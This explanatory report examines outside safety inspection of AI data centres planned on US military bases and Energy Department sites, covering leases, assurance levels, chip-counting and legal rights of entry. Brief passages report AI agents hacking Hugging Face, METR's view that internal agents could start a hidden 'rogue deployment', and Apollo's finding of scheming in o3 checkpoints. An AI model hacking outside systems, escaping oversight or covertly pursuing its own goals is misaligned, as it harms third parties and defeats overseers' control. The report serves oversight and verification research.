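# Outside safety inspection of secured and military AI compute sites

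## Which computing sites are being secured, and who wants to inspect them

An outside safety inspection of an AI computing site is a check of the machines and the models they train and run. The inspectors work for neither the company that runs the machines nor the government that controls the land. Inspectors have done comparable work at nuclear plants and chemical factories for decades, but the practice barely exists at AI data centres, and some of these sites are becoming harder to enter. Since 2025 the United States government has offered private developers land on military bases and old nuclear sites, and several of the largest data centres now planned would be built on this fenced federal land.

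A *secured compute site* is a data centre closed to outsiders by armed guards, a military command or secrecy rules. Its *operator* is the company or agency that runs the computers. Its *host* is the government body or state that controls the land and can refuse entry. An *outside auditor* is independent of the operator and the host, and is called an *inspector* once physically on site.

### What a frontier data centre contains

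A frontier data centre is one large enough to train or serve the most capable AI models. It runs on accelerators, which are chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks. Each server holds a handful of accelerators and each rack holds dozens. A fast internal network joins the racks so that thousands of chips can work together on one model. Storage systems hold the training data and the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. Scheduling software assigns jobs to chips and logs what ran. Much of the rest of the campus is power and cooling equipment. A current top-end accelerator, with its share of cooling and networking, draws around two kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt site could run roughly half a million of them.

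Much safety testing can be done remotely, by sending questions to a model over the internet and studying its replies. Remote testing does not establish whether the tested model is the one in use, whether the company is training a second model at the same site, or how many chips it has. An inspector inside the building can count chips, trace cables, collect logs at the source and attach instruments that the operator does not control. Looking at the equipment reveals little by itself, because a rack training a dangerous model looks much like one answering customer-service questions.

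### The move onto guarded land

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Defense, Interior and Energy departments to find federal sites and lease them competitively for projects of 100 megawatts or more, according to *Pentagon's real estate mission* (CoStar). At two kilowatts per chip, the smallest qualifying project could hold about 50,000 accelerators.

In March 2026 the Army chose two firms to negotiate with. The investment firm Carlyle would build at Fort Bliss, Texas, and CyrusOne, a data-centre company owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, would build at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. Under the terms in the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), the companies finance, build, operate and eventually dismantle the centres on land the Army still owns. Neither firm is an AI developer, so the chips may belong to a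 third company, and the firm that signs the lease may know little about what they compute.

In return, the Army wants computing power more than rent. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Army would receive a dedicated portion of each centre's capacity for AI-driven weapons and decision-making systems. Developers could also pay in electricity or infrastructure, according to CoStar, and an Army spokesman told the outlet that developers may sell the excess capacity. The size of the Army's share depends on leases that the parties were still negotiating in mid-2026. *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, published by In These Times, reported that the Fort Bliss land had been leased to Carlyle by December, and counted two real deals among at least a dozen candidate military sites.

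The Army widened its offer in November 2026 to nine further installations: Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Fort Bragg, Pine Bluff Arsenal, Fort Hood, Fort McCoy, Fort Rucker, Blue Grass Army Depot, Tooele Army Depot and Sierra Army Depot. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Army will reject proposals for a data centre alone, prefers a data centre with its own power plant, and would consider a power plant by itself. Two of the nine, Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, had been under study since the spring. *以土地换算力* ("Trading land for computing power"), by the Chinese journalist 李, puts the Fort Hood site at about 207 acres. The Fort Bliss site is nearly seven times as large.

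The Air Force wants to raise money by leasing unused base land for private AI data centres. In October 2025 it opened five bases to bidders: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey, Davis-Monthan in Arizona and Robins in Georgia (*Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Projects there must be worth more than $500 million (*Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers*, AVweb). In April 2026 it added twelve parcels on three Alaskan installations, Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson and Clear, where the developer handles everything from financing to long-term operation (*Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The Alaskan terms, quoted in *Air Force Eyes Arctic AI Boom With New Data Center Push* (ClearanceJobs, 2026), allow the government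 to buy computing or power from the projects but forbid bidders to build such purchases into their plans, so an Air Force base could host a data centre that does no military work.

The Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and former enrichment plants, picked four sites in July 2025. They have fared very differently:

- **Paducah, Kentucky.** The asset manager Brookfield will develop and operate a campus as part of a privately funded investment of more than $100 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).
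- **Savannah River, South Carolina.** The contractor Amentum is negotiating a phased lease for a data centre with its own gas and later nuclear power. The choice of Amentum is not a final award, as NNSA (2026), the department's nuclear security agency, pointed out.
- **Oak Ridge, Tennessee.** The department received proposals and has turned them down for now to concentrate on Paducah and on Portsmouth, Ohio, Hellbender Press reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (2026).
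- **Idaho National Laboratory.** The department planned to choose developers by 19 December 2025. Its local office had identified nearly 44,000 acres, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025); the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, describes an offer of more than twice that.

Portsmouth was not among the four, but it has become the largest project. The plan comes from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, and the department announced it in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). The federal Permitting Council (2026) describes the project as a "frontier training AI data center", which makes it the clearest case of guarded federal land meant for training the most advanced models.

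| Site | Size and lease | Who would run it | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss | about 1,384 acres | Carlyle | first operation due in fiscal 2027 | U.S. Army |
| Dugway | about 1,201 acres | CyrusOne | first operation due in fiscal 2029 | U.S. Army |
| Nine more Army sites | 25 years, extendable | winning bidders | proposals due 18 January 2027 | Cook |
| Five Air Force bases | about 3,100 acres, up to 50 years | winning bidders | selection was due in January 2026 | AVweb, Air & Space Forces Magazine |
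| Three Alaskan installations | 4,700 acres, long-term ground leases | winning bidders | proposals were due 29 June 2026 | CoStar |
| Paducah | 1.8 gigawatts | Brookfield | completion expected in 2031 | U.S. Department of Energy |
| Savannah River | 1 gigawatt | Amentum | lease talks since July 2026 | NNSA |
| Oak Ridge | parcels of 95 and 150 acres | nobody at present | proposals declined for now | Hellbender Press |
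| Idaho | up to 100,000 acres | winning bidders | selection was due in December 2025 | Hogan Lovells, Exchange Monitor |
| Portsmouth | 10 gigawatts | SB Energy plans the project | partnership announced in March 2026 | U.S. Department of Energy |

The Fort Bliss and Dugway leases are to run for 50 years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026).

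The announced sizes are uncertain. The local utility, El Paso Electric, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the Army plans a centre at Fort Bliss with a projected demand of 3 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million accelerators. Yet 李, drawing on the *Financial Times*, puts the investment there at about $2 billion. The figure for Paducah is $100 billion for 1.8 gigawatts and its power supply, so $2 billion would pay for a small first phase at Fort Bliss, or perhaps for buildings without the chips. An inspection plan for Fort Bliss would have to allow for both a small site and the full 3 gigawatts.

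### Why operators and governments harden sites

Military bases attract developers partly because they have plenty of spare land, often well away from houses. They also have established security perimeters, which appeal to operators of frontier data centres, who have three main security concerns.

One threat to these sites is theft of a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a hand-sized drive. A thief who copies it gets a model that was very expensive to train and can remove its safety training. Guards and staff vetting make it harder to walk out with a drive, but they don't stop an intruder who comes in through the network, so the most cautious operators also cut or restrict outside connections.

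An intruder could sabotage a site without copying anything, by disabling the cooling or tampering with training data so that the finished model misbehaves in ways its developer does not expect. Power is another weak point. The Army's November offer requires a leased site to restore power within an hour of a grid failure and keep it running for at least 14 days, according to Cook.

The third fear is physical attack. In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck three commercial data centres run by Amazon Web Services in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain (reported by the *Guardian* and recounted in Nieberg, 2026, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*). A base's guards would help against a truck bomb or a small raiding party. The benefit of being on a base is less clear against a state with missiles, because a data centre that stands on a base and reserves part of its capacity for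 weapons systems is a more obvious military target than one in a business park.

These defences also obstruct inspectors. A site that admits few visitors, vets everyone and bans outside electronics has good reason to stop an outsider carrying measuring equipment.

### A base address does not make a site classified

Classification applies to information, not land. A government classifies information when it judges that disclosure would harm national security; the American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A *clearance* is official permission to see information up to a given level, normally granted after a background investigation. To see particular information, the holder must also have a *need to know*, meaning that their work requires it. A system has an *air gap* when it has no network connection to the outside world. Classified systems may have one, as may unclassified systems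 such as a bank's backup vault.

None of this comes automatically with a lease on a base. According to *Air Force planning to lease land at bases* (Mesch, 2025), the Air Force intended its 2025 leases for commercial rather than military uses. A tenant that sells computing to customers elsewhere must connect them to its machines, so the machines cannot be air-gapped. An inspector would need the tenant's consent and permission to enter the base, but might never see a classified document. The base commander could still refuse entry for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

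Four cases follow, and they call for different inspections.

A *commercial site on base land* holds privately owned machines used for private-sector work, as the Alaskan projects might. The difficulty for inspectors is getting onto the base. The information inside is mostly trade secrets, which auditors routinely handle under confidentiality agreements.

A *shared site* serves both commercial and military users. Fort Bliss and Dugway would be shared sites if the Army takes its share of the computing. According to 李, the Army's long-term aim is a campus that combines commercial computing with the processing of sensitive military data. An inspector can examine the rest of a shared site if the military's machines have their own hall, power feed and network, but if military and commercial work share racks, even a chip count may reveal something secret.

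With a *commercial model on a classified network*, how the model is used may be more secret than the model itself. Commercial models already run on such networks. An outside auditor can often test the public version elsewhere, but it is harder to check whether the copy on the classified network is the same model and what its users have changed or connected to it.

A *state's own military AI site* is the hardest for an outsider to inspect, because the same government operates and hosts it, there may be no public version of its models to test, and no commercial customer can insist on an audit. The closest precedents are the classified supercomputers that the American nuclear weapons laboratories have run for decades.

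### Who wants to inspect

So far the most prominent demands for information about these sites have concerned water, power and local safety. In May 2026 El Paso's member of Congress wrote to the Army Secretary about the Fort Bliss project's scope, location, environmental effects and security implications (*Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*, 2026). In Utah a Goshute tribe opposes the Dugway project because it fears for its groundwater, according to KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal*. Even the utilities know little about the Fort Bliss project. El Paso Water told The Texas Tribune that it had only preliminary information, and El Paso Electric deferred to the base's leadership on where the power would come from. Utilities usually know a good deal about large data centres, so outsiders may lose a common source of information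 before any dispute about AI begins.

Three kinds of outside auditor might want to check the AI itself. One is a private audit firm, which usually enters by contract with the operator, sometimes because a state audit law requires the operator to hire one. It typically checks whether a developer follows its own safety procedures. It can be quick and technically strong, but the company under audit generally pays it, and its contract does not bind the base commander at a military site.

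A regulator is a public agency with statutory powers. Unlike a private firm, it can demand records and penalise a company that withholds them. Those powers apply only within its jurisdiction, and a state agency that wants to inspect a federal base is dealing with another government.

An international body would inspect on behalf of other states, to check whether a country is keeping a promise, such as a limit on the size of training runs. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does it for chemical plants. No treaty gives anyone that role for AI. An international inspector would also need the strongest evidence, because the government being inspected may have both the motive and the means to forge records, some of which a private auditor could accept on trust from an operator.

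## Deciding what the inspection must establish

How much an auditor can accept on trust depends on what the audit has to prove. An inspection could aim to count the chips, find out what they computed, or check that nobody can steal a model, and a visit that achieves one of these aims may not achieve the others.

An investigation at OpenAI shows how little a visit can cover. In July 2026 the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen in training (MINT Research, *Frontier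 AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026), so the reviewers could not pursue the cause even though they were working inside the company. METR believes that investigators would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff to find the cause, which could take weeks or months (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

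### Six claims and where the evidence lies

**The inspection must establish how many chips the site holds.** The operator can supply purchase records and an inventory, but inspectors have to visit to check them against the chips in the racks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that, given political agreement, inspectors could be counting chips and checking their unique identifiers within a year. Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits, but the same paper puts secure versions at least two years away. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rates compulsory hardware inventories as hard to achieve because no central body has the power to demand them.

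**What the chips ran.** Records provide only part of the evidence an auditor needs. The auditor can check the *declared workload* (the computing work an operator says its chips are doing) by *re-execution*, which means running a sample of the work again on trusted machines to see whether the results match. Those machines can be off-site if the operator lets its code and weights be sent there. It is harder to show that the chips did nothing else, because an operator can leave a job out of its logs. For that, the auditor also needs evidence from inside the building, such as power or network measurements.

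An inspection may need to establish which model the work at a site produced. Training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) connect a finished model to that work. An auditor working from anywhere can check whether the tested model is the one in public use by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' replies. If the model runs on a classified network, someone with access to that network has to make the comparison.

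**How the model behaves.** Remote tests usually suffice if the developer gives enough access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, begun in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. Tests of public products could not have reached those models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

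Apollo Research, a safety organisation, wants outsiders to examine checkpoints as well. It expects signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, to appear midway through training and no longer be visible by release. Apollo has tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. MINT Research reports that in one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. This difference is a good reason to test more than one checkpoint. But the tendency grew during this run, so the result does not show that dangerous behaviour disappears before the final version.

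The inspection must establish whether the safeguards are on. An auditor can test the filters on a public service remotely, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that versions made for a government agency may have different guardrails. For a military copy, the auditor therefore needs to see the actual settings, and to see them again whenever they change.

The inspection must establish whether the model weights are secure. Inspectors can check much of the network security without a visit, through documents, staff interviews and simulated break-ins. They have to visit to see who can open a server cage, whether staff can carry a drive out and where the cables lead. On a military base, the host may regard its guard arrangements as secret.

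### Four levels of assurance

After choosing a claim, the auditor has to decide how much deception the audit must withstand. An *assurance level* describes how much an audit's conclusion still depends on trusting the audited party. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, while an AAL-4 conclusion should hold even if a well-funded company is trying to cheat. Each level includes all the access available at the levels below it. AAL-4 includes *attestation*, a signed statement that a chip produces about its identity, software or activity.

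| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Access | Methods | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | remote queries to several model versions, with safety filters on or off; written statements by the company | private test sets; limited attempts to defeat safeguards; interviews with key staff | achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | months at least; $1 million or more | some model internals; samples of logs and training data; records of how the company allocated its chips | repeating some of the company's own tests; matching tested models to deployed ones; interviews across departments | early to mid-2026 |
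| AAL-3, high | several years; several million dollars a year | full model internals and training data; computing records with cryptographic proof of origin; authority to examine anything | continuous monitoring of models and chip use; review of major decisions as they happen | possibly early 2027, with significant investment soon |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous; several million dollars a year | tamper-evident logs throughout; short-notice inspections of facilities | attestation; destructive tests of sample hardware; unannounced visits; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers | possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

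Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost figures are very uncertain. But a few million dollars a year is small compared with the $500 million minimum for an Air Force project, so cost is unlikely to keep auditors out.

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but not undisclosed training runs or deliberate concealment. An AAL-2 audit can also catch negligence, favourable test results picked from a larger set, and procedures that exist only on paper. The auditor still assumes that the sampled records are typical and that the company is not actively lying.

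AAL-3 is the first level at which auditors should detect major undisclosed training runs. It depends on monitoring equipment working as intended, so an operator that had compromised the equipment or the chips' supply chain could defeat it. AAL-4 should expose even fairly small hidden runs and copies of a model with the safeguards removed. The remaining risks are entirely new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

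Brundage and colleagues include short-notice site inspections and hardware checks only at AAL-4, which they called infeasible at the time of writing. They expect that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take a company's claims about its computing on trust. A company could therefore pass an AAL-2 audit without anyone counting its chips.

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could still use existing technology to count chips on a site visit. But nobody can yet carry out a full AAL-4 audit, in which independent evidence from hardware, logs and people would expose a determined cheat. An auditor could now add a chip count to an AAL-2 audit to learn the site's capacity, but would still rely on the operator's records for what the chips did.

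Pilots since January 2026 have not made AAL-4 feasible. The four companies gave METR access only to models and information, and the OpenAI review did not cover the training run. The closest step came in August 2026, when AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage leads, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on hidden questions. The test ran in a protected computing environment where Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the weights, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that a 2024 trial had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

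The pilot used attestation, one of the AAL-4 methods, on a real commercial model. But MINT Research notes that it ran on a single chip, that the evaluators could not inspect all the code, and that Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. An AAL-4 auditor could not rely on the audited company in this way. The published accounts mention no chip count or unannounced visit. The test concerned a model's behaviour, so it could not have revealed what else Google's chips were running.

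### Matching claims to sources of evidence

AAL-4 describes the confidence an auditor should reach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works out what evidence could produce that confidence when one state checks another. It starts from two statements, that every declared use of the chips follows the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. If both are true, all use complies. Each statement splits in two, which gives the four rows below.

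They then propose six layers of evidence, each meant to cover all four rows by itself. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Evidence from people can be relevant to any row, so the table shows only the technical layers.

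| What must be true | Features inside the chips | Network taps | Sensors such as power meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared work really happened | signed records of what ran | traffic fits the declared work | re-execution reproduces the results |
| The declared models and data meet the rules | tests inside protected chips | tests on separate trusted chips | tests on separate trusted chips |
| The declared chips did nothing else | signed records without gaps | no unexplained traffic | no unexplained power use |
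| No large group of chips is hidden elsewhere | chips that refuse forbidden work | sealed servers that refuse forbidden work | tracking of chips from factory to destruction |

The last two entries in the bottom row could change places, since neither depends on a tap or a meter.

A state that cheats will choose the row where detection is least likely. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, the state would hide a data centre, and better checks on the other rows would not raise its risk of being caught. Baker and colleagues therefore judge the whole scheme by its weakest row, though they warn that a state might also combine small violations from several rows. The scheme covers work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, so it could miss smaller jobs.

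Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around the technical layers until substantial further research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Staff at a military site may be few, carefully vetted and liable to prosecution for revealing secrets, so these methods may produce weaker evidence there than elsewhere.

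### An example: a training limit at a shared site

Suppose a developer trains models at a shared site on an Army base. The site has 50,000 accelerators, and the Army uses a fifth of them. The developer says that no training run there exceeded an agreed limit of 10²⁶ operations. If each accelerator performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, all 50,000 together would reach the limit in about 23 days. In a year they could perform roughly 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, or sixteen times the limit.

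The auditor must then account for the site's chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour. According to Scher and Thiergart, the operator has to argue that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation to fit into them. Here the limit is about 6% of the site's yearly capacity, so the auditor must explain at least 94% of it. The Army's fifth of that capacity alone is more than three times what may remain unexplained.

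**At AAL-1**, nobody needs to enter the base. The auditor obtains the developer's written statement about its training runs, interviews key staff and tests the finished model remotely. If the model is surprisingly capable, the auditor might question the size of the run, although better algorithms could also explain the capability. At most, the auditor can conclude that nothing contradicted the developer.

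**At AAL-2** the auditor also gets chip allocation records and samples of the training logs and data, and can check the developer's arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight in use for each token, or fragment of text. A model with one trillion weights in use, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit; with 20 trillion tokens it would go over. This check would catch a miscalculation or careless bookkeeping, but not a second run that the developer had kept out of every record. AAL-2 does not call for a chip count, but one would help here. If the developer had 40,000 chips and the allocation records covered only 30,000, the auditor would see that 10,000 were unaccounted for.

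**At AAL-4** the auditor needs a verified count of the chips in both halls, tamper-evident logs, attestation or outside measurements to check those logs, and the right to arrive at short notice. Several independent teams would do the work, some probably with security clearances. They would have to consider that the Army, as host, might help hide a run.

The Army is unlikely to open its logs, but there are two ways to avoid asking for them. One is to narrow the claim to the developer's hall and check that no chips move and no data cables run between the halls. The other is to make a large training run impractical in the Army's hall. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. A group could still answer text queries but could not exchange data fast enough to train efficiently as part of a large run. Inspectors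 would check the cabling and install cameras without seeing any code. The Army would have to accept slower links, which might rule out work with images or video, and new training methods could make the slow links less of an obstacle to large runs.

An inspection's result applies only to the site inspected. Developers can spread a training run across several data centres, and Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run. If a developer's promise covers all its training, the auditor needs the same evidence from every site where the developer has chips.

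## Obtaining a legal right to enter

An inspector needs permission from both the operator and the host to collect evidence inside a secured compute site. A law that requires a developer to hire an auditor therefore does not necessarily require a base commander to let the auditor in.

American military commanders have wide discretion over who enters their bases. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), a security officer at a naval weapons factory in Washington withdrew the identity badge of a short-order cook who worked there for a private restaurant company, and the Supreme Court held that the Navy did not owe her a hearing. An auditor visiting a private tenant on a base would be in much the same position, unless a lease, statute or treaty gave the auditor a stronger right to enter.

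### Army leases let the Army inspect its tenants

The Army is offering its land through *enhanced use leases*, which are long leases of land that a military department wants to keep but does not need for now. The U.S. Code lets the department's head set any terms he or she thinks will promote national defence or the public interest. That power is broad enough to cover a clause admitting safety auditors.

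The leases already give the landlord, the Army, a right to inspect. Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026), in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*, reviewed the Army's offer for Fort Hood, Fort Bragg, Fort Bliss and Dugway. They found that it includes inspection rights, which they describe as typically more limited in private ground leases. Such rights can be broad, as in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Notice of Availability for Leasing* (2020), which offered hay fields in Pennsylvania under the same statute. Its standard form allows the United States, "its officers, agents, and employees", to enter at any time for government purposes, including inspections. If a data-centre lease used the same words, an outside auditor could enter only as the Army's agent, and would then be working for the host.

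The Army's January 2026 request for proposals, reproduced in SamSearch's *Enhanced Use Lease for Commercial Data Centers* (2026), also makes the tenant responsible for complying with all applicable federal, state and local laws, as amended over time. The clause covers only laws that already apply, so it does not extend one state's AI audit law to a site in another, such as Illinois law to a site in Texas or Utah. It also binds only the tenant, whereas audit laws apply to AI developers. Carlyle and CyrusOne would hold the leases at Fort Bliss and Dugway, and a developer that rented chips from either firm would not have signed the lease.

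Environmental clauses offer better models. Under the hay lease, the tenant must follow the instructions of any federal, state or local agency with power to prevent pollution. Those instructions become conditions of the lease, so a tenant that ignores the state regulator risks losing the land. Hammett, a project manager at Savannah River, wrote in a letter about a proposed lease that the Department of Energy would keep the right to enter the property to clean up contamination. The letter also gave the federal and state environmental regulators their 90 days' notice of the lease. An AI safety clause could combine these features by reserving access at the start and naming the outside bodies that may use it.

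Bidders are in a poor position to ask for such a clause. Under the January request, the main lease terms are not negotiable and the Army settles any conflict between the documents at its sole discretion. The Army can still add a clause. It says it chose the Fort Bliss and Dugway developers conditionally and left the final terms to exclusive negotiations, and it has not yet chosen tenants for the nine further bases. Once a 50-year lease is signed, changing it will be harder. The U.S. Code requires leases to let the government revoke them at any time, which would put the Army in a strong position in later talks, but it also lets the department waive that power. Banks lending billions for a data centre will probably want the waiver.

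The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* says the Air Force will make "every effort" to move the base fence, where feasible, so that people can reach the data centre without going through base security. Where the Air Force cannot move the fence, data-centre staff must meet the base's security requirements, and visiting auditors would presumably have to do the same.

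When the federal government is a customer of the data centre, its purchasing contract typically includes audit rights, incident reporting and rules on handling data, as Doran and colleagues point out. The audit rights belong to the government, so an outside auditor could use them only on its behalf.

### The model-testing terms that President Trump revoked

In January 2025 President Biden tried to make model testing a condition of using federal land. In Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), he told the Defense and Energy departments to find sites for frontier data centres and lease them to private firms. Bidders were to describe the training they planned and their security measures, including rules on which people and materials could enter.

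The order's lease terms would require tenants to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including the security of model weights. Data-centre owners or operators would have to sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body in the Commerce Department, to facilitate evaluations of their models. The memorandum would cover every model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", so a developer could not avoid testing by training a model elsewhere and moving it in. Tenants would also take part in recurring assessments of the models' implications for national security.

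Even in force, these terms would have fallen well short of an outside inspection. The institute could have tested the models remotely, and the order gave it no right to enter a building or count chips. The institute is also part of the government that would have owned the land and might have bought the computing. Both departments could leave out any term they thought did not serve national defence or the public interest.

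These instructions are no longer in force. President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, in section 4 of the order that replaced it, and a note in the U.S. Code confirms the date. The leases now on offer came later. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the Department of Energy issued its four requests for proposals between 9 September and 31 October 2025. The Air Force issued its own in mid-October. An Army spokesperson said in 2026 that the Army's data-centre leases would be its first, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. Bidders for the Army sites still had to supply a security plan covering cyber, physical and supply-chain risks, a requirement similar to one part of the old terms.

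Military departments can still lease land on such terms despite the revocation. If a department wrote the testing memorandum into a lease, the tenant would be bound to it by contract, and a later president could not cancel that contract simply by revoking an order.

### State audit laws and the base gate

Illinois has the only American law that requires outside audits of frontier developers. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check whether they comply. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement does so a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It also has rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results (summary in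 LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks, which are plans for handling catastrophic risks. The law firm Akerman finds no clear mechanism in either state for checking that developers follow their plans. An earlier version of California's bill, described in the California Assembly's *SB 53*, would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Under the enacted version, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

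A developer arguably cannot escape Illinois regulation by moving its chips to a military base in Texas. Illinois regulates the company, whose framework must cover its frontier models, including the risks of using them internally, wherever the chips are. The auditor needs training logs, test results and interviews, and the company can provide most of these at its own offices. If a developer kept its only logs on a base, it would be responsible for any difficulty the auditor had in getting them.

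For a commercial model, this argument is fairly strong if the auditor wants only documents, but weaker if the auditor wants to enter the site. Some bases are *federal enclaves*, land over which a state has given its lawmaking power to the federal government. State laws already in force at the transfer generally continue there, but later ones usually do not apply unless Congress allows them or the state reserved the power to make them. A state AI law passed in 2026 would therefore usually not apply in an enclave created during the Second World War.

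But not every base is an enclave. Military OneSource, a Defense Department service, counts 46 installations in 17 states where, on all or most of the land, the state shares jurisdiction or the federal government is merely the owner. Even the Army's own lawyers have had trouble working out which law applies. Castlen and Block's *Exclusive Federal Legislative Jurisdiction* calls for ending exclusive federal jurisdiction altogether. An auditor would have to look up the history of the particular parcel. Even on a true enclave, the objection works best against an order to admit a state inspector and has little force against an order to hand over records at a company's headquarters.

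*Intergovernmental immunity*, a separate obstacle, bars a state from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it or its contractors. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a workers' compensation law that singled out federal contract workers at Hanford, a former plutonium site. The Illinois audit duty covers large developers whether or not they work for the government, so it should survive a claim of discrimination. But demanding entry to a hall that the Army runs would be direct regulation. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Court held that Kentucky could not make federal installations obtain state permits, even though Congress had told them to meet pollution standards, because Congress had not clearly agreed to the permit requirement.

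The state laws are also limited in scope. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government (Mayer Brown, 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely tracks California's definitions, so its law probably has the same gap. If so, an auditor with physical access to the Army's servers could still have no mandate to examine how the Army uses the model.

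The federal government is trying to limit state AI laws. Executive order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, threatened to withhold some of their broadband funding and called for federal legislation to override conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and Illinois passed its audit requirement seven months later. The order also tells those drafting the federal legislation to exempt state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure". A requirement to audit a developer's safety procedures is probably not covered by that exemption, but a state law requiring data centres to keep inspectable chip records might be. Even then, the protection would be limited. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports an objection by the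 Center for American Progress, a think tank, that the part of the order on withholding funds contains no such exemption.

Geography also limits the states for now, because none of the named federal sites is in Illinois or New York. Edwards Air Force Base and Sierra Army Depot are in California, which has no audit duty. If a commander at one of the other bases turned an auditor away, Illinois could pressure only the developer, perhaps by treating the audit as incomplete. That would at least give developers a reason to arrange access for auditors before renting chips on a base.

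### European law reaches the model and stops at the building

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers than any American state has, but they apply to models rather than sites. Under Articles 91 and 92, the Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform many tasks. If the documents are insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk across the Union, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

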